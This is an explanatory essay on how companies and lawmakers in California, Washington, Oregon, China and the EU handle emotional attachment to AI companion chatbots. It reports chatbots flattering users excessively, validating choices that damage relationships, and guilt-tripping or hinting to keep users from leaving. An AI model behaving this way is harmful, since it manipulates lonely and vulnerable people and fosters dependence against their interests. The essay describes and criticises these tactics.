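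In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. The company estimated that replies that broke the guidelines had fallen by about 80% in actual use, and it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

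These results show that a company can fairly quickly change what its chatbot says about relationships. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines and graded the replies itself, and better replies don't necessarily make people rely on ChatGPT less. OpenAI could test whether they do by following the same users over time to see if they become less attached.

Researchers outside OpenAI have built similar tests. In August 2025, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face released INTIMA, a set of 368 messages based on Reddit posts about AI companions. They checked whether models' replies reinforced companionship, for instance by flattering users, or maintained boundaries, for instance by suggesting they seek human support. All four models reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries, though newer models have since replaced them.

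A chatbot could do well on such a test by telling everyone to talk to a friend. That may be good advice for someone who has been avoiding their friends, but it could hurt someone who has none. Shi and colleagues recommend regular prompts to share a concern with a friend, relative or professional, but they don't report testing these prompts either. A person with nobody to call might benefit more from help finding a local choir or writing to a cousin.

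### Changing what companies are rewarded for

Shi and colleagues also want regulators to make companies separate emotional support from engagement metrics. A company could do this by leaving emotional conversations out of the data it uses to train reward models, and out of its comparisons of how often people return to two versions of a chatbot. Chai's experiments suggest this would make some difference, because changing what the reward model predicted changed how people used the app.

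However, much of a model's sycophancy can appear before the model is trained on people's preferences, so the chatbot might still validate users too much. The company would also have to recognise which conversations were emotional, and its software would probably miss a lonely man who talks to the chatbot about football every night.

A ban on manipulative replies to goodbyes would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times. These replies delay people only briefly, so a ban would do little to reduce the time people spend on companion apps. Its main benefit would be letting people leave without being made to feel guilty.

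Lawsuits can also change which designs are profitable. Under California's companion chatbot law, people injured by a company's violation can claim $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if those are higher. On the earlier estimates for Character.AI, a subscriber who talked for two hours a day contributed $9.41 a month before fixed costs, so a single $1,000 award would cancel out nearly nine years of those contributions. But people can sue only over what the law requires or forbids, and California's first law doesn't forbid a company from making an adult dependent on its chatbot.

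### How California dropped its limits on engagement

That law, SB 243, originally included such a limit. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly, companies would have had to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. The clause would have protected adults too.

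The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the clause restricted speech. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the group's view that chatbot addiction wasn't clearly serious enough to justify restricting "all users, especially adults". Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. In September they also removed the requirements for outside audits and for reminders every three hours to users not known to be minors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill.

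These changes won over a technology industry group that had opposed the bill and turned child safety advocates against it (CalMatters, 2025). In Tech Oversight's *SB 243 Remove Support* (2025), campaigners warned that the weakened bill would give parents and users "a false sense of protection".

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in force since January 2026 requires companies to tell adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. A widow who knows that her Replika is software gets no notice. If she mentions suicide, the company must refer her to a crisis service, but the law does not otherwise stop it from encouraging her to talk all night. Every three hours, the company must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

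### Stricter rules for children

California's second law goes much further, but only for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

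SB 1119, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day with each company's chatbots. Push notifications are also off by default, as is memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support or discouraging breaks. Most of these rules start in July 2027.

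Adam's Law also addresses validation directly by targeting "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". That should cover a chatbot that calls every homework answer brilliant, but it may not cover one that tells a girl she was right to stop speaking to her sister, because that reply contains no praise. Cheng and colleagues showed that replies like this can make people less willing to repair a relationship.

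The rules for children could also apply to some adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. A company that chose the second option would have to limit an isolated 50-year-old to two hours a day until it knew he was an adult. Eichen and Leong also expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it defines companion chatbots by what they can do, not by how companies sell them.

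Washington State has banned many of the tactics that keep attached users engaged, but again only for minors. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from prompting minors to return for companionship, promoting isolation from family, or simulating loneliness or guilt when minors try to leave. It isn't clear whether this covers hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say, the tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. Such a hint doesn't simulate distress, although a court might decide that it discourages a break. Adults get a notice at the start and every three hours, and chatbots mustn't claim to be human.

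Oregon's law also takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that the law restricts reward systems designed to prolong minors' use, much like the clause California dropped, and bars chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors.

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that seven of them require reminders every three hours for adults as well as children, and that all of the laws require companies to respond to suicidal users. It adds that some states apply certain content restrictions to everyone to avoid verifying ages. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws don't take effect until July 2027, WashU Law reports, so it will be some time before anyone can compare results across states.

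### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

Federal bills would mostly protect children too, though some of their provisions reach adults. The GUARD Act, as Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to remind all users every 30 minutes that they aren't talking to a human. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists the SAFE Bots Act and the CHAT Act among the proposals in Congress.

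Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order in which the Trump administration tried to discourage state AI laws by setting up a task force to challenge them in court. The order also called for a national law that would override many state rules but not those on child safety, which gives states another reason to leave adults out of their laws.

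In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. The companies include OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and it gathers information but does not impose limits.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further than any of the American laws. They covered AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users, including adults. The draft barred companies from designing these services to replace social contact or cause dependence, and required them to let people leave easily. Companies also had to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene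 if they found signs of addiction. The draft also required them to help older people, a group that American companion laws don't single out, set up an emergency contact.

The European Union relies on broader rules. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Loneliness may not count as a "social situation", and significant harm may be hard to prove when a chatbot merely keeps someone at home. Since August 2026 companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions in a non-binding resolution. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on addictive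 and manipulative design, which could protect adults more directly.

| Rules | What an isolated adult gets | Limits on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| New York | AI notice daily and every three hours; crisis referrals | None |
| California, SB 243 | AI notice only if they might be misled; crisis referrals | Break reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law | Nothing new, unless a company applies it to everyone | Time limits and bans on some tactics, for children |
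| Washington State | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis referrals | Ban on manipulative tactics, for minors |
| Oregon | AI notice only if they might be misled; crisis referrals | Limits on reward systems, for minors |
| China (December 2025 draft) | Break reminders, checks for dependence and an easy exit | Ban on designing for dependence, for everyone |
| EU AI Act | AI notice unless it is obvious | Only if manipulation or exploitation is likely to cause significant harm |

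### Should the law protect adults from companions they like?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection is partly about paternalism. Adults are allowed to drink alone or watch television all day, and many would resent a government limit on how long they could talk to a chatbot. A time limit would also do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. The 80-year-old in Bloom's example, who has dementia and no visitors, would not benefit if the chatbot stopped after two hours and had forgotten them by the next morning.

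Supporters of regulation can reply that rules against manipulation leave adults free to choose. A ban on guilt-tripping doesn't stop a man from spending all evening with an AI girlfriend, and helps him only when he decides to leave. Washington State's law treats the tactics it bans as unfair business practices. That legal category already protects adults from dishonest salespeople, so extending the ban to adults wouldn't require a new principle. Time limits that people set for themselves are also hard to call paternalistic.

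A rule could still take away a comfort that someone values. People who used Kirk and colleagues' cooler models were no worse off, but they hadn't spent years with a companion. For someone who has, a sudden change in the companion's personality can feel like a death. A government could reduce this harm by applying new rules to new users first, but that would leave the people already most attached unprotected for longer.

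### The privacy cost of finding lonely users

Rules that protect only vulnerable people require companies to find out who is vulnerable. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* argues that vague duties towards minors will push companies to collect too much personal information or restrict everyone. California's approach may reduce this data collection for people who use apps. Their phone's operating system will send the app their age bracket, one of four, so the chatbot company won't need to see a passport. People who use a website may still have to show identification or let software estimate their age from their face.

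Loneliness is harder to establish than age, and a record of it is more sensitive. Suppose 0.15% of users are heavily attached, as OpenAI estimated, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both error rates are invented). Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only about 12% of those flagged would be heavily attached. The company would then hold a list of people it considered emotionally dependent, and the list could pass to a new owner if the company failed, as Character.AI's chats may.

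A company can stop its chatbot from pleading with users to stay without identifying which of them are lonely, because it can remove those replies for everybody. Supporters of China's approach might answer that a company can't help people it hasn't identified. That is true of suicidal users, for whom the privacy cost is easier to justify.

### Would people move to worse products?

People who dislike a restricted chatbot can switch to another, and evidence from pornography suggests that some would. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues examined American states that had required pornography sites to check ages. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and the people searching included adults who didn't want to show identification. Companion users can also run an open-weight model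 on their own computer, where no company can add reminders or crisis referrals.

Someone in love with a particular companion may install an open-weight model to avoid the rules. But most people who use chatbots for company use general-purpose assistants, and many never set out to find a companion. They are less likely to switch because ChatGPT has become slightly less effusive, so rules for the largest assistants could still reach them.
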